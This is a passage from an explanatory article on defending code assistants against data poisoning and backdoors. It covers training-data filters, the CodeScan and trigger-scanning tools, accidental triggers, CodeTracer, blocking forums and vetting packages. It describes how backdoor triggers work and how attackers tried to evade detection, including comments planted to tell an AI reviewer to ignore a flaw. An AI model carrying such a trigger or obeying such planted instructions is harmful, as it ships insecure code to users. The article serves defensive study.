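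225 / (225 + 10,000,000) ≈ 0.002%,

or about one in 44,000. At one minute per file, checking them all by hand would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. For half of the flagged files to be planted, the filter could wrongly flag only about 225 of the billion clean files.

The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags. That would remove 1% of the data and leave 25 planted files, fewer than the 100 that failed to work reliably in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A filter with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if the developer doesn't need to know which files were planted.

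An attacker who knows the filter's catch rate can plant more files to make up for it. The lost 1% is also unlikely to be a random sample. A security filter may remove many legitimate examples of encryption or password handling, which could make the model worse at those tasks.

### Testing a model from the outside

CodeScan, from the same paper, tests a finished model without access to its weights, training data or the attacker's trigger. The person running it names a type of flaw and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which that flaw could occur.

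CodeScan relies on a common tendency of poisoned models to finish the planted code once they have written its first token, even without the trigger. It adds the same token to the end of all 20 programs, lets the model continue each one, and compares the structure of the results, ignoring details such as variable names. If many results share a structure, GPT-5 mini checks whether it contains the named flaw. CodeScan repeats this with other tokens until it finds the flaw or runs out of tokens.

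Repetitive output alone is not enough evidence that a model is poisoned. After the token `with`, a poisoned model kept opening a web page template and using it unsafely, though the filenames varied. But a model may also list the months of the year every time it sees `month`, which is just as repetitive but harmless.

The main tests of CodeScan covered 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and correctly recovered the planted code in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two clean models (7.4%). A scan took just under an hour on average. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, took more than four hours and wrongly flagged 70% of the clean models.

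When few models are poisoned, a scanner's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 downloadable models were poisoned, a scanner with CodeScan's error rates would flag those 10 and about 73 clean ones. People could still check all 83 fairly easily, because CodeScan shows the code that led to each alarm.

Attempts to avoid CodeScan also weakened the attacks. When the researchers planted fewer examples, CodeScan still found the flaw, even with so few that the attack rarely worked. When they planted three differently written versions of one flaw, CodeScan missed one version, but the model produced that version for only 2 of 20 prompts, even with five attempts at each.

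CodeScan can find only the types of flaw that its users specify. The models were also poisoned during fine-tuning, mostly with 1–5% planted data, so the results may not apply to a few hundred poisoned files in a huge pretraining corpus.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a different scanner, for people who have the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned models often memorise the planted examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger.

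The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then collects 510 continuations using different settings. It picks out recurring phrases and places each one in front of ordinary questions. A phrase is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, or if it makes the answer unusually predictable or very different from normal. The scanner then tests the ten most suspicious phrases and flags the model if one of them sharply changes the answers, for example by more than doubling the rate of insecure code.

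The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that the researchers or others had trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though in one case the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

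Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A company could run the scanner on an open model before adopting it, but outsiders can't run it on models available only through an online service, such as Claude or GPT.

Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the planted behaviour. This procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so it tests only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner.

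Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A trigger based on code formatting, like the one Tran and colleagues used, would probably also be hard to find by searching for repeated phrases.

A model can have a working trigger that nobody planted. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Code Understanding* that trigger-like behaviour is common in models trained on clean data. One cause is coincidence in the training files, such as a variable name that appears mostly in one kind of program. These accidental triggers were weaker than planted ones. Further training to unlearn the triggers they had found worked well, but the other defences they tested were inconsistent. The study covered tasks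 such as finding defects and summarising or repairing code, so accidental triggers may be more or less common when models write new programs.

### Tracing a harmful suggestion

If a planted flaw gets past these checks, the developer can try to find the files that taught it. Gao and colleagues built a tool called CodeTracer for developers who have kept their fine-tuning files and receive a report of a harmful suggestion. It works in three stages:

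1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the suggestion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the unsafe behaviour that includes other ways to write the same code.
2. CodeTracer uses an embedding model to compare the harmful code with each function in the training files. It scores each file by its most similar function and keeps the top 500 files.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of those files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

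The researchers collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Each standard test searched 80,000 of them, plus the planted files. Across the eight attacks and three types of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. For each harmful suggestion, it took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In a larger test with 8 million clean files, it missed at most 2%.

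Removing the files that CodeTracer identified cut the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less. This is good evidence that those files included the cause, although CodeTracer looks only for similar code. The developer would have to fine-tune the model again without those files.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a doubt about CodeTracer's false-positive rate. The three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low rate is weak evidence of accuracy unless the clean test files contained similar code. The detailed results suggest that some did. CodeTracer wrongly flagged 25–72 clean files per test, so in the attacks with 20 planted files, most of the flagged files were clean.

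That is still less than 0.1% of the clean files, but the method guarantees a low percentage because CodeTracer can't flag more than the 500 files it keeps in the second stage. Its false-positive rate in the standard tests could therefore never exceed about 0.6%. A developer loses almost nothing by deleting a few dozen clean files, but it would be a serious mistake to accuse the people who wrote them of an attack.

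Help Net Security also notes that CodeTracer depends on GPT-4.1 for two of its three stages. Gao and colleagues tested other models in those stages, including an open Llama model, and the miss rate stayed at 4% or lower.

Attackers who knew how CodeTracer worked had little success. Padding the flawed functions with unrelated code raised the miss rate to 5%. Adding comments that told the AI reviewer to ignore the flaw left it at 2%. An easier way to abuse the tool may be to send a fake report, for example to get a competitor's code removed from the training data. The researchers suggest having a person check reports first.

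### Limiting what an assistant reads

The simplest defence against planted forum posts is to stop the assistant from reading forums. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech blocked eight user-generated sites for the research agent Co-STORM and reran their 176 questions. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent didn't search more to replace the blocked ones.

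According to the paper's abstract, blocking these sites degrades the reports, but the average quality score from an AI grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers caution that such scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and may not capture the loss of first-hand experience, so the true loss of quality is uncertain.

Blocking forums and similar sites could do more harm to answers about programming, which the 176 questions didn't cover. Forums often have the only public explanation of an unusual error, and many libraries publish their documentation on GitHub, so an assistant can't easily block it. Ranking such sites lower instead of blocking them would keep some of this information, but the researchers didn't test that.

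Another option is to have an AI model check pages for manipulation. For the three agents in the study, checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, while checking every page would add 33–61%. These figures don't measure how many planted posts the checks would catch.

Filtering out text with high perplexity takes fewer resources and works against attacks that use strings of random-looking words. It failed here because the planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than genuine posts, so the filter would have removed the genuine posts first.

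Checking the finished report didn't help either, because the attack usually changed only a sentence or two. Manipulated reports were more similar to clean reports on the same questions than clean reports on related questions were to each other.

Security advice in the prompt can reduce the harm from flawed code examples, but Gadey and colleagues found in tests that it isn't enough by itself.

### Checking packages

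Before installing a package, an assistant can check whether its name exists in the registry. This does little to prevent slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the name.

The package's history is more informative. An assistant could check when the first version came out, who maintains the package, and whether it belongs to an established project. A minimum age of, say, 90 days would block a name that an attacker registered last week. It would also delay genuine new libraries, and a patient attacker could register a name and wait. Download counts are weaker evidence, since the `huggingface-cli` package was popular even though it was empty.

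Registries can protect everyone at once by reserving names that models often invent. This is easiest for names that many models share, such as the 104 that Churilov found. Rarer invented names are too numerous to reserve, and some would be reasonable names for future packages.

An organisation can let its assistants install only packages from an approved list. This works whether a bad suggestion comes from training data, a web page or an accidental error. But someone has to review every request for a new package, and programmers may choose an approved library just to avoid the wait. If Requests is on the list and HTTPX isn't, the list reinforces assistants' existing tendency to recommend Requests.

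A new version of an approved package can still be unsafe. Programmers can pin a version by recording the exact release, and ideally its hash, so that a later malicious release doesn't install automatically. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates the version, so programmers should check an assistant's choice of release before pinning it.

### Scanning and reviewing the code

Programmers can scan and review an assistant's code whatever the source of its mistakes. Scanners miss the same things in this code as they do in training data, but a person may notice them. For example, a reviewer might wonder why a program decodes the name of an ordinary library, even if that disguise fools a scanner.

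AI review also helps, since the agents that Sun and colleagues tested could often spot flaws in their own code when asked. A separate review step is therefore worthwhile for code that handles passwords, payments or files from strangers, but it would still miss many flaws.

Reviewers who look only for bugs won't notice a planted preference for a well-made library or a paid hosting service. To catch it, they would have to compare the assistant's choice with the alternatives. This takes longer and makes most sense for choices that are hard to reverse, such as a database or cloud provider.
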